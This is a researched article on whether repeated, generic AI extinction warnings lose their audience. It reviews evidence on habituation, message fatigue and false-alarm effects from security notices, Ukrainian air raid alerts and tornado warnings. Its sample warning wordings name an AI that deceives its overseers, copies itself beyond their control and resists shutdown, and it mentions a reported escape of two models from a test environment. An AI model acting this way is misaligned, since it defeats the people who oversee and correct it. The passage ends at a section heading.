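# Audience fatigue with AI risk warnings, and what keeps a warning effective

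## What counts as a generic warning about AI, and what would it mean for one to stop working?

Since 2023, researchers, company executives and campaigners have repeatedly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some warn of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the warnings are short and general, and some people worry that audiences who hear them year after year will stop listening. Communication researchers have found that people can stop responding to health campaigns, storm warnings, air raid sirens and computer security alerts, and much of the evidence relevant to AI comes from those fields.

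### The extinction statement of 2023

The standard example of a generic warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared that award and led AI research at Meta, had not signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no other Meta leaders had signed either.

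The sentence warns of human extinction but leaves out how AI would cause it, when, how likely the signatories think it is, and what anyone should do beyond treating it as a priority. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, omitted these things on purpose. He told Roose that 22 words could unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, and that a list of thirty interventions would have diluted the message. In a longer text, he told a reporter, "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

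He had a recent example of how detail can lose support. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published a letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories, and Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The center's statement didn't ask for a pause, and Altman signed it. Meyer was more critical of giving up detail to gain support, arguing that it let executives advertise the power of their technology without agreeing to anything that might limit them.

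Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected to the wording. They wrote that the phrase "risks from AI" is ambiguous and suggests a machine acting on its own, although a reckless or malicious person using AI could do the same harm much sooner. They wanted to hear less about what to worry about and more about what to do.

A generic warning is one in which the speaker names a broad danger without saying what would happen, how, by when, how likely it is or what to do. The 2023 statement fits this definition in every respect but one, since "extinction" is a definite outcome.

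### One warning in three versions

It helps to have the same warning in several wordings. The three below are illustrations, and so are their figures.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Generic | Advanced AI could bring catastrophe, and the world must take the danger seriously. |
| Mechanism | An AI system that works alone for days could deceive the people overseeing it, copy itself to computers they do not control and resist shutdown. If it then disabled hospital networks, patients in intensive care would die. In 2026 two AI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment. |
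| Dated | The mechanism version, and then: We put at 70 per cent the chance that by 31 December 2028 an AI system will have copied itself out of its developer's control and run for a week. If none has, count that against us. Ask your representative to vote for a law that makes outside testers check for this ability before release. |

The deception, the copying and the resistance to shutdown come from the list of researchers' fears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The escape comes from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which mentions it in passing.

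The mechanism wording is higher in specificity than the generic wording. Specificity is how fully a warning identifies the harm, the victims, the mechanism and the evidence. The dated version is also a falsifiable warning, because its author says which observations, by which date, would count against it. Those observations would not refute it, since a forecaster who says 70 per cent expects to miss three times in ten. The date is for the escape rather than the deaths, so that an audience could check the forecast before the worst had happened. Finally, the request is meant to raise efficacy, the belief that a recommended action works and that one can carry it out. Whether it does so depends on the reader, who may doubt the law or the representative.

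Real warnings are often specific in some ways and generic in others. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems under control, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. His warning includes a probability and a time frame, but no chain of events leading to extinction and no request for action.

### Five things a warning can lose

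Whether a warning "works" depends on what response counts as success. Researchers on safety signs often use a model by Wogalter and colleagues, which *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility* summarises. In this model, a warning passes from a source through a channel to a receiver, and a bottleneck at any stage can prevent it from affecting behaviour. This section distinguishes five ways an AI warning can fail.

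People first have to see a warning and register it. When the 2023 statement appeared, CNN complained that newsrooms had treated it as "just another headline" and that some had left it off their home pages. But low notice doesn't necessarily mean that the audience is tired of warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. Most people who didn't watch the group's channel had probably never come across it, so they could not have grown tired of its warnings.

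Concern is how worried people say they are when asked. Salience is how high they rank the issue among the problems they think important, which is a much harder test because they have to weigh AI against other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, around 60 per cent of people had said they were concerned about humans losing control of AI.

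A warning loses credibility when people hear it but do not believe it or the person giving it. Some readers took Hubinger's figure for "fear marketing", Axios reported, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a similar charge about the pause letter of March 2023, saying that executives called for a moratorium and none of them kept to it. Disbelief and low salience are easy to confuse in a poll. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people why they disagreed with the 2023 statement, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others answered that the world had more pressing problems, an answer that someone who believes the warning could also give.

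Finally, a warning can stop prompting people to act, whether by writing to a politician, changing their vote, joining a group, or at least looking something up. Trippenbach and colleagues note that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through all the open letters and summits.

These five do not rise and fall together. Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 US adults within days of the statement's release and estimated that 59 per cent of the population agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 15 per cent. But 68 per cent worried about AI's effects on their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. So a majority accepted the claim and most people got on with their day. (The 15 per cent is itself soft. In the organisation's previous survey, which offered words in place of numbers, 66 per cent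 had called extinction "not at all likely".)

Worry without action is just as common. Trippenbach and colleagues found in November 2025 that three years of prominent extinction warnings had left concern steady and produced no mass mobilisation. They were arguing for campaigns about jobs and children instead, so they had a reason to emphasise the failure, but the pattern is familiar from other hazards. *A Walk in the Park?*, a study of weather warnings, cites earlier research showing that people who perceive a risk do not necessarily protect themselves against it. The main theories of fear appeals explain this gap by efficacy: to act, a person must feel threatened and also believe that there is something useful to do.

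A warning can only stop working if it once worked, so a weak response doesn't by itself show that repetition is to blame. Rethink Priorities asked its question about daily worry in April 2023, before the statement came out, and again in June, and the answers were almost the same. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak response to extinction warnings by people's avoidance of thoughts about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of comparable personal experience. These reasons would apply as much to the first warning as to the fiftieth. Evidence that an audience has tired must therefore show that the response has fallen from an earlier level among people who had encountered the earlier warnings.

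### Three ways to lose an audience

Suppose the response really has fallen. At least three different things could have happened to the listener.

The simplest way for a warning to stop working is habituation, a weaker response to a stimulus because it has been repeated. *Habituation to pain*, a review of the research, uses a definition from biology by Rankin and colleagues (2009), which excludes cases where the senses or muscles are merely tired. *Learning in Plants* lists the typical features. Habituation comes faster when the stimulus is weak or the repetitions are close together, and it spreads to similar stimuli. The response recovers after a long pause, or after something strong and new. If AI warnings work the same way, ten organisations issuing much the same sentence would weaken the audience's response to all of them, and the remedy would be to pause or change the message. Changing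 the message would also lose its effect over time, because subjects habituate to novelty too. However, open letters are very different from the stimuli that trigger reflexes, so this is a loose analogy.

Message fatigue is a reported state of being tired of many similar messages, even though the audience still notices them. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. It builds up over time. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* cites the World Health Organization's description of pandemic fatigue as a gradual loss of motivation to follow protective advice. A related response, reactance, is resistance to a message felt as pressure or manipulation, and it can follow a single message. Researchers detect that sense of pressure with questionnaire items such as "The message tried to manipulate me", which is reproduced in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction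 Informational Video*. People who feel this way need fewer messages, or gentler ones that leave the decision to them, because a louder message would make things worse.

A warning can also stop working because people notice it but distrust it. They need a reason to believe it, such as a better record, an honest account of past misses or a different messenger. One possible source of distrust is false alarms, which are warnings of events that then don't happen. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings issued that turn out to be false alarms, and the false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, is any drop in people's trust or response caused by earlier false alarms. Distrust also has sources other than failed predictions. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats concern about deception as a separate motive from the threat to freedom that sets off reactance, and talk of "fear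 marketing" reflects that concern. An undated warning of extinction can't strictly be a false alarm, because it sets no deadline for the event, but people may still treat it as one.

In ordinary speech, people mix habituation, distrust and vagueness together. *Communicating Risk for a Climate-Sensitive Disease* reports interviews with county health officials in California about valley fever, a lung infection that people catch from dust. An official in Fresno County explained why the county could not simply announce windstorms. The official said the message "will die out so fast", which sounds like habituation, and that it is "like crying wolf", which is distrust. The official also complained of vagueness, saying that nobody knows whether the danger starts at winds of 10 miles an hour or 60, but admitted to not having seen the research.

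Misjudging why a warning has stopped working can do damage, because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. A shocking new film might regain the attention of a habituated audience, but it would annoy one that already feels manipulated. A year of silence may relieve fatigue, but it doesn't help a warner whom people think dishonest. Patiently publishing evidence might restore trust, but it adds more messages for readers who are already tired of them.

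### The claim and its rival

The claim under test is that vague AI warnings lose attention when repeated, and that specific, falsifiable, actionable ones do not. Testing it requires measuring whether the response to the generic version in the table falls with repetition while the response to the dated version does not. An experiment showing that the dated version persuades more people on first hearing would be useful, but it would leave the claim open.

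A rival claim is that repetition makes an unfamiliar idea acceptable. Lichtenberg sets out two versions. The Overton window, named after the policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of positions that are politically safe to hold, and it shifts as people repeat ideas that once sounded fringe. In an availability cascade, a concept from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, a claim seems more plausible simply because it keeps appearing, whether or not it is true. On this view, the vagueness of the 2023 statement was useful. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its preamble that it wanted to "open up discussion" and to let people see how many experts shared the concern, and a vague sentence that hundreds of people can sign serves that purpose better than a precise one that only forty can. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece, says that company founders repeated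 their warnings and the public believed them, much as the rival claim predicts.

Research on health messages gives some support to both sides. *‘Cough and sneeze into your elbow’*, a field study of hygiene messages, says that people have to see or hear a message before it can influence them, but that too much exposure may cause fatigue and reactance. Men in the study had the highest intention to comply after one or two exposures and women after more, though the researchers interpret this difference cautiously. Both claims could be true of AI warnings, for different outcomes. An editor may give the tenth open letter less space than the first, while a senator may find its contents less embarrassing to repeat.

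Lichtenberg cites a resignation post from September 2026 that drew over 100 million views, while similar posts had drawn 6.1 million in 2024 and about 1 million in February 2026. The increase suggests that the public had not simply stopped noticing such warnings. But views measure attention, not belief, and he partly attributes the response to public opposition to data centres, which had hardened in the intervening months.

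## How do researchers measure whether people have stopped responding to a warning?

To detect a fall in response, researchers must test the same people more than once and know how many warnings they received in between. Few studies do both. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reviewed eleven earlier studies of computer warnings, none of which had followed people from one day to the next. In seven, the researchers had inferred habituation from a poor response. In one of these, 81 per cent of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56 per cent of those who ignored it blamed their daily exposure to warnings. These participants may have been right, but nobody had recorded how they responded before the daily exposure began.

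Researchers use measures ranging from brain scans to questionnaires. Measures of attention and behaviour show that responses clearly decline as warnings recur, but the questionnaire results are much less certain.

### Brain scans and eye movements

When a person sees the same picture again, parts of the brain respond less strongly, an effect that neuroscientists call repetition suppression. The person's eyes also rest on fewer points of the picture, usually without the person noticing. Vance and colleagues used both effects to track habituation to security warnings in 15 people aged 19 to 29. They scanned each person's brain and tracked their eye movements while warnings appeared on a screen, at the same time each day for a five-day working week.

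In each day's session, participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. Twenty warnings appeared four times in identical form. Another 20 also appeared four times, but the researchers changed their look each time by adding a symbol, turning the background red, or making the warning jiggle or zoom in. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and 20 of these were new to the participants each day. The new images let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness, because a tired person would respond less to new images as well as to old ones.

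Responses fell within each session and from day to day. The average number of fixations (points where the eyes rested) dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Participants regained some attention overnight, starting each day with about 0.37 more fixations on a warning than at its last showing the day before, but this did not make up for the loss. In the brain data, the overnight recovery was no longer significant by the fifth day.

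Changing the look of a warning slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the researchers' model of the eye data, each repetition within a session reduced fixations by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and about 0.20 for a changing one. Attention to the changing warnings recovered no better overnight than attention to the unchanging ones.

Vance and colleagues explain the results with a theory from the 1970s. According to this theory, people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it and unconsciously compare later warnings with that model. Warnings that match the model suppress the response until one that differs restores it.

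But people who look at a warning less may still heed it because, as Vance and colleagues point out, someone who knows a warning well can recognise it at a glance. They also admit that seeing dozens of warnings in quick succession while lying in a scanner is very unlike ordinary life. Eye tracking would be easy to use on AI headlines. It would detect the earliest failure described above, when people no longer register a warning, but it couldn't show whether they believed what they had read.

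### Whether people heed the warning

To see whether the loss of attention affected behaviour, Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment outside the laboratory. They built an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and had tested them on these four permissions. They counted a warning as heeded when a student rejected such an app.

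Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part for at least seven days. They saw an average of 4.74 notices a day, and about a third of the notices listed a forbidden permission. The notice always looked the same for 55 students, while for the other 47 its appearance changed each time, rotating through 16 designs.

Both groups started by rejecting 87 per cent of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students with the unchanging notice rejected 55 per cent and those with the changing notice rejected 76 per cent. In the researchers' statistical model, each notice lowered the odds of rejection by only about 2.7 per cent for the unchanging design and 1.2 per cent for the changing one. But the average student saw about 71 notices, and at 2.7 per cent each, that many would cut the odds to roughly a seventh of their starting value. Rest helped here too, roughly doubling the odds of rejection after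 a day or more without a notice.

False alarms are another possible cause besides habituation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learnt that the danger wasn't real. Vance and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the changing notices were equally empty threats, yet students kept heeding them. Because both groups saw false alarms, these can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups, but they could still explain the 11 points that the changing group lost and a similar share of the other group's loss.

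The two groups also differed only in how the notice looked; the list of permissions varied from app to app in both. The experiment therefore supports redesigning a warning, but it doesn't show that new arguments about AI will prevent fatigue.

### Seventeen million phones in Ukraine

Civilians under bombardment have more reason than the students to keep responding to warnings, because ignoring one could kill them. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) tested whether they do, using location data from mobile phones. A smartphone app named Air Alert announced the start and end of each air raid alert by region, and the same alerts went out through sirens and social media. The researchers matched 3,256 alerts between March and September 2022 with the movements of about 17 million phones, roughly 60 per cent of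 those in the country.

They used an event study, measuring how far phones in the region moved during each minute from ten minutes before each alert to thirty minutes after it. Civilians could not predict the exact minute of an alert, so if movement was steady beforehand and jumped immediately afterwards, the alert almost certainly caused the jump. On average, movement rose sharply after an alert as people hurried to shelter.

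Over the months the jump shrank. People responded most strongly from March to June and considerably less from July to September.

A smaller jump could also mean that people had found safer places closer by, so the researchers checked the altitude reported by phones. In the first months, phones moved downwards after an alert, as expected if their owners were going into cellars. If people had later been swapping distant shelters for basements, this downward movement should have grown, but it almost disappeared.

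People could also have been following the "rule of two walls", official advice to stay indoors with at least two walls between oneself and the street. To check this, the researchers looked at phones that stayed at least 100 metres from home throughout the alert, and at phones that kept moving throughout. Their owners were unlikely to be sheltering indoors, yet their response declined almost exactly as much as everyone else's. The government had been publicising the rule since at least 16 March, so most people probably knew it from early on.

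People might also have learnt to discount inaccurate alerts. To test this, Van Dijcke and colleagues calculated how often alerts in each area had been false alarms over the previous 3, 7 and 14 days, then compared areas above and below the median. The response fell by a similar amount in both groups.

Time spent under alert did make a difference. In March and April, people responded alike whether they had recently spent many hours under alert or few. In later months, the response fell further among those with more hours, although the researchers call the difference marginal in their discussion. They conclude that the pattern is consistent with "alert fatigue".

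This conclusion depends heavily on ruling out the alternatives, and the researchers' label covers both weariness with alerts and getting used to danger. Their test for false alarms is also less decisive than it looks, because it compares areas with one another. The chance of a missile hitting any particular street may have been low everywhere, so people in both kinds of area could have responded less because they decided that sheltering wasn't worth losing another night's sleep. Researchers can't tell from phone movements whether people are worn out or have judged the risk to be low.

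The researchers estimated the effect on casualties using data from the early months, when more movement after an alert was linked to fewer casualties. They calculated that the alerts had prevented casualties equal to 35 to 45 per cent of those recorded. They also estimated that 8 to 15 per cent of the casualties in the later periods could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. These figures assume that movement kept protecting people as well as it had in the spring, though the researchers adjusted for changes in how deadly the attacks were.

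The lost response could also return. Around public commemorations such as Independence Day, the Ukrainian government issued nationwide warnings based on credible intelligence about Russian plans. On those days, people responded about 50 per cent more strongly to local alerts than they usually did to similar alerts in the same period. People 275 kilometres from the front line responded about half as strongly as people right beside it. Many people who had stopped running for shelter would evidently still run when they had another reason to think the danger was real.

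### Asking people whether they are tired

Researchers use questionnaires to measure how people feel about warnings. Most use the message fatigue scale that So, Kim and Cohen published in 2017. Its four components are perceived overexposure (the sense of having received too many messages on a topic), redundancy (the sense that the messages repeat one another), exhaustion (feeling worn out by them) and tedium (finding them boring).

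Respondents say how far they agree with a series of statements, which researchers adapt to the topic. The exhaustion items in *The Relationship between Future Anxiety Due to COVID-19 and Vigilance* include "I am burned out from hearing that COVID-19 is a serious problem" and "Health messages about COVID-19 make me want to sigh." An item in *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value* measures whether messages seem redundant: "Messages about COVID-19 are all beginning to sound the same to me." A pollster could replace "COVID-19" with "AI" in these statements. But a single survey would measure only how tired people were when they answered. Respondents averaged 4.2 on the exhaustion items, on a scale from 1 to 7, which doesn't show whether they had once been less tired.

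Researchers disagree about whether the components of message fatigue add up to one thing or two. *Revisiting the Psychometric Properties of the Message Fatigue Scale* (2025) presents evidence for a single dimension, from a survey that questioned people twice about COVID-19 and influenza vaccines. Lin, Chang and Lu (2025), in *Tailoring dengue health communication*, instead group overexposure and redundancy as a judgement about the "message environment", and exhaustion and tedium as the "audience response". They surveyed 814 adults in Taiwan about warnings of dengue, a mosquito-borne disease. In regions with little dengue, men and people who thought themselves safer than those around them reported more overexposure. In the south, where nearly all the cases occur, less educated people reported more boredom and disengagement.

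This dispute would matter in a poll about AI. Someone who follows the subject closely could agree that the warnings are numerous and alike without being tired of them. If pollsters combined that observation and weariness in one score, they would overstate fatigue among the most attentive people.

Fatigue is also hard to separate from information overload, the feeling of having more information than one can handle. In the survey of 5,776 US adults for *Cancer Information Overload and Message Fatigue* (2026), people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. The distinction affects the remedy, because someone who has read the same AI warning thirty times might welcome a break from warnings, while someone confused by contradictory claims about AI might welcome a clear summary.

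People's reports can also differ from their behavior. Lin and colleagues found more fatigue in the dangerous south of Taiwan than elsewhere, although the government ran the same campaign nationwide. They recruited people through their own social media networks, so this comparison is rough. In Ukraine, people in the most danger responded most strongly. People may be tired of warnings and still act on them, though the hazards and measures differed between Taiwan and Ukraine.

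### What fatigue does to persuasion

*Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024) pooled 18 studies with 24,236 participants. People who reported more fatigue tended to have weaker intentions to follow the advice, or more beliefs that contradicted it. The average correlation was −0.25. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, about 6 per cent in this case, so fatigue is a modest predictor of how people respond.

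The results also varied widely between studies, and the differences the researchers examined mostly didn't explain why. The average is therefore a poor guide to a new topic like AI, where the link could be much stronger or close to zero.

Fatigue may weaken a message through reactance or inattention. Lin and colleagues cite research by Guan and colleagues on COVID-19 messages, in which fatigue was associated with both reactions, and both were associated with weaker intentions to take precautions. Reactance is much easier to notice than inattention, so a campaigner who judges the public mood by angry replies to an AI warning will overlook the people who scrolled past it.

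The correlation may also arise because people who never intended to follow the advice have a reason to find it tiresome. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* reports surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, in which those with more pandemic fatigue said they followed health advice less. To test directly whether fatigue affects compliance, the researchers then ran an experiment with 1,584 people. They manipulated the loss of motivation that forms part of pandemic fatigue, and this reduced people's intention to comply.

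The experiment is good evidence that being worn down can cause people to give up. However, pandemic fatigue includes weariness with protective behaviour as well as with information about the disease. Most people have been asked to do very little in response to AI warnings, so they have little protective behaviour to grow tired of.

### Whether more warnings cause more fatigue

There is only weak evidence that people tire of warnings because they have heard too many. *No more messages*, a 2025 review of 35 studies on health messages, lists exposure as a strong predictor of fatigue, but 16 of the studies were surveys and only 7 were experiments. In a one-off survey, people report how many messages they have seen and how tired of them they are at the same time. People who are irritated by the messages may notice and remember more of them, which alone would produce a correlation between exposure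 and fatigue.

Li and Shen (2026), in *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*, questioned US adults twice about messages on COVID-19 and influenza vaccines to check whether exposure in the first round predicted fatigue in the second. Within the second round, people who reported more exposure also reported more fatigue, which is the usual pattern. But people with more exposure in the first round reported less fatigue in the second, and so did people who had intended to look for more information.

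Perhaps exposure is partly a sign of interest, and people who want to know about vaccines see more messages about them and mind them less. The drop-out rate suggests another explanation. Of the 601 people in the first round, only 305 answered the second. If people who had seen many messages and were getting tired of them were the most likely to skip the second questionnaire, the heavily exposed people who remained would be unusually patient, and exposure would appear to protect against fatigue.

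Because of this risk, the panel can't show that repetition is harmless. But the same study found both the correlation that one-off surveys usually report and its opposite, so those surveys prove little.

Experiments assign messages at random so that people's interest in a topic doesn't determine what they see. *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* (2024) varied how many advertisements about distracted driving people saw each day for nearly two weeks. Compared with people who saw unrelated messages, those who saw the advertisements thought more about them and felt more reactance, but did not report more fatigue. Their anger rose steadily with further exposures, even though the experiment was short compared with more than three years of AI warnings. The researchers also concluded from later analyses that the two dimensions of fatigue should stay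 separate, agreeing with Lin and colleagues in the dispute over the scale.

An average can also hide opposite changes in different groups. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises a 2023 experiment that repeatedly exposed 845 people to messages about climate change. With repetition, people with an unfavourable view of scientific authority found the messages more exhausting and harder to follow, and became less supportive of measures against climate change. The opposite happened among people with a favourable view. If the same is true of AI warnings, more letters from eminent scientists could harden opinion on both sides while barely changing the polling average.

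Some evidence also supports the rival claim that repetition helps a message. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, researchers sent 2,588 people either one or three messages about climate change and followed their opinions for up to ten weeks. People who received three messages stayed persuaded for longer, though the advantage was short-lived.

Repetition can even strengthen one response while weakening another. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Raunak Pillai and his co-authors texted 607 US adults news headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, during their daily lives. After 15 days, the participants rated the headlines they had seen before as more true than new ones, but the wrongdoing in them as less unethical. People could similarly come to accept that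 AI might cause a catastrophe while feeling less and less disturbed by the idea. A pollster who asked only about belief would miss that second change and think the warnings were working.

### Tiredness with an issue in the news

Most of these experiments used campaign messages. Public argument about AI is more like a long-running news story, in which the subject stays the same while the events and speakers change. Researchers call the tiredness caused by such stories "issue fatigue". People who have it lose interest in the issue, feel overloaded with information about it and get annoyed by it.

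Gurr and Metag (2023), in *What Leads to Audience Issue Fatigue?*, studied issue fatigue among Swiss news users during the Brexit negotiations. They surveyed the same people three times between April and June 2019, and their coders classified 1,275 reports on Brexit from 36 Swiss news outlets. Respondents said which outlets they used and how often. By combining these answers with the coded reports, Gurr and Metag could estimate which coverage each person had received without asking anyone to remember how many Brexit stories they had seen.

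The number of reports had no significant effect on fatigue. People became slightly more tired of Brexit if their news repeated old information, presented the issue in a complicated way or focused on political tactics over substance. An increase of one standard deviation in each of these features went with an increase of only 0.04 standard deviations in fatigue. Negative tone, sensationalism and conflict made no significant difference in the main analysis. The audience's average fatigue barely changed, from 2.78 on a five-point scale in the first survey to 2.77 in the third.

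Brexit had been in the news for about three years by the first survey, so people who tire easily may have stopped paying attention long before it. Only 636 of the original 1,338 respondents remained in the analysis, and Gurr and Metag did not measure what people saw on social media. The features of the coverage also overlapped so much that the researchers had to test each one in a separate model, so an apparent effect of repetition may partly be an effect of complexity or of talk about tactics.

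Even so, this study is the closest of them to the situation with AI. It gives some reason to consider how much is new in each AI warning before counting the warnings. It also suggests that journalists could tire their readers by covering warnings as company tactics, as they do when they debate whether a forecast of extinction is "fear marketing". An effect of 0.04 in Swiss coverage of Brexit is weak evidence for either idea.

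### Using these measures on AI warnings

Air raid alerts are unusually well suited to this kind of research because each one starts at a known minute, reaches everyone in a known area, means the same thing and calls for one action. Warnings about AI usually have none of these advantages. One person may see several in the week a researcher publicly resigns and then none for two months, while a colleague sees none at all. The content also varies, from a sentence about extinction to a report of a model that escaped a test. If people respond less to a later warning, they may have tired of warnings, or the later one may have been worse.

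AI warnings appear irregularly, which should help protect them from habituation. In the app store experiment, a day's rest restored part of the response, so if habituation made people pay less attention to an open letter in May, their attention has probably recovered by September. This reasoning doesn't apply to attention lost through distrust.

The measures therefore differ in how well they would work for AI. The equivalents in the last column are suggestions.

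| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Use on AI warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans and eye tracking (Vance and colleagues) | Loss of attention, even when people are unaware of it | Belief and action | Good for repeated headlines in a laboratory, where researchers control exposure |
| Heeding a notice (Vance and colleagues) | Loss of a specific behaviour as warnings accumulate | Whether people habituated or learnt that nothing bad happens | Fair, if each warning makes the same small request, such as signing a petition |
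| Movement after an alert (Van Dijcke and colleagues) | The response of a whole population to real danger | People's reasons | Poor, because few AI warnings call for immediate action; web searches in the following hours are a weak substitute |
| Message fatigue scale (So, Kim and Cohen) | Weariness and the sense of hearing the same thing again | The cause of the weariness, and people who no longer answer surveys | Good as a questionnaire, but researchers must ask the same people more than once |
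| News panel with coded coverage (Gurr and Metag) | Which kinds of coverage tire people | Social media, and fatigue from before the study | Best suited to irregular exposure and changing content, though costly |

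## Do warnings that do not come true cost the warner credibility?

Tornado warnings in the United States are useful for studying whether false alarms weaken later warnings. The National Weather Service names an area and a period in each warning, so researchers can check afterwards whether a tornado came. About three in four warnings are false alarms. Forecasters have long feared that people who hear so many will stop taking shelter. But *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) points out that few researchers have looked at whether people actually become complacent.

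### Places where tornado warnings are often wrong

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found evidence of a false-alarm effect in US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. In a regression that held other factors constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (a typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. Simmons and Sutter estimated that if forecasters issued warnings more readily, the benefit of catching more tornadoes would be roughly cancelled out by the harm from additional false alarms.

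For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 weather events and asked what people had done. They then compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio for the previous three years. Each extra percentage point lowered the odds that a household had taken any protective action by about 2 per cent, so a ten-point difference would lower them by about 18 per cent. Only 11 per cent of the households they tried responded, and the researchers urge caution about the results.

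In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that neither a county's false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. They ran four online surveys with 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States. The average respondent's county had a false-alarm ratio of about 87 per cent, and roughly 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the past five years had been a false alarm.

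These results conflict less than they seem to, because people don't know the false-alarm ratio where they live. Lim and colleagues' respondents put it at 39 per cent on average, less than half the true figure, and their guesses were practically uncorrelated with the actual ratios. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio was above half in most areas. The Weather Service doesn't announce that a warning was false, so people have to judge from what they see. If frequent false alarms do put people off sheltering, it is probably because people remember sheltering needlessly, rather than because they keep count.

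Residents also disagree with forecasters about what a false alarm is. Officially, a warning is a false alarm even if a tornado touches down just outside the warned area or shortly after the warning expires. Residents who see the damage nearby may well consider it a near miss and be glad of the warning. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them talked about being lied to. Two counties with the same official false alarm ratio can therefore differ in how many of their warnings residents consider false, because more of the official false alarms in one county were near misses.

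The studies' results may also differ because of limits in their data. Lim and colleagues calculated each county's false-alarm ratio from about 13 warnings on average, so chance must have affected it considerably, and such noise tends to hide a real effect. Their respondents also reported their behaviour from memory, sometimes long afterwards. Simmons and Sutter had nineteen years of national data, but they had to infer behaviour from deaths. Together, the studies make a moderate false-alarm effect more likely than none, though they give little evidence that the public counts a forecaster's errors.

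People's feelings about false alarms are also kinder than the fable of the boy who cried wolf would suggest. Lim and colleagues asked how people feel when a warned tornado doesn't come, and they reported more relief and gratitude than during the warning and no more anger. About 58 per cent said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions. But 44 per cent said they would be more critical of it, and 55 per cent would look for more information before acting. (These are predictions about themselves, and people tend to flatter themselves.)

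In the small town of Carnation, an evacuation alarm has sounded repeatedly without a disaster. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real: "I just don't trust it anymore."

Forecasters can also lose trust by failing to warn of an event that happens. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. An AI researcher who keeps quiet for fear of being wrong therefore also risks their reputation.

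### An experiment with icy roads

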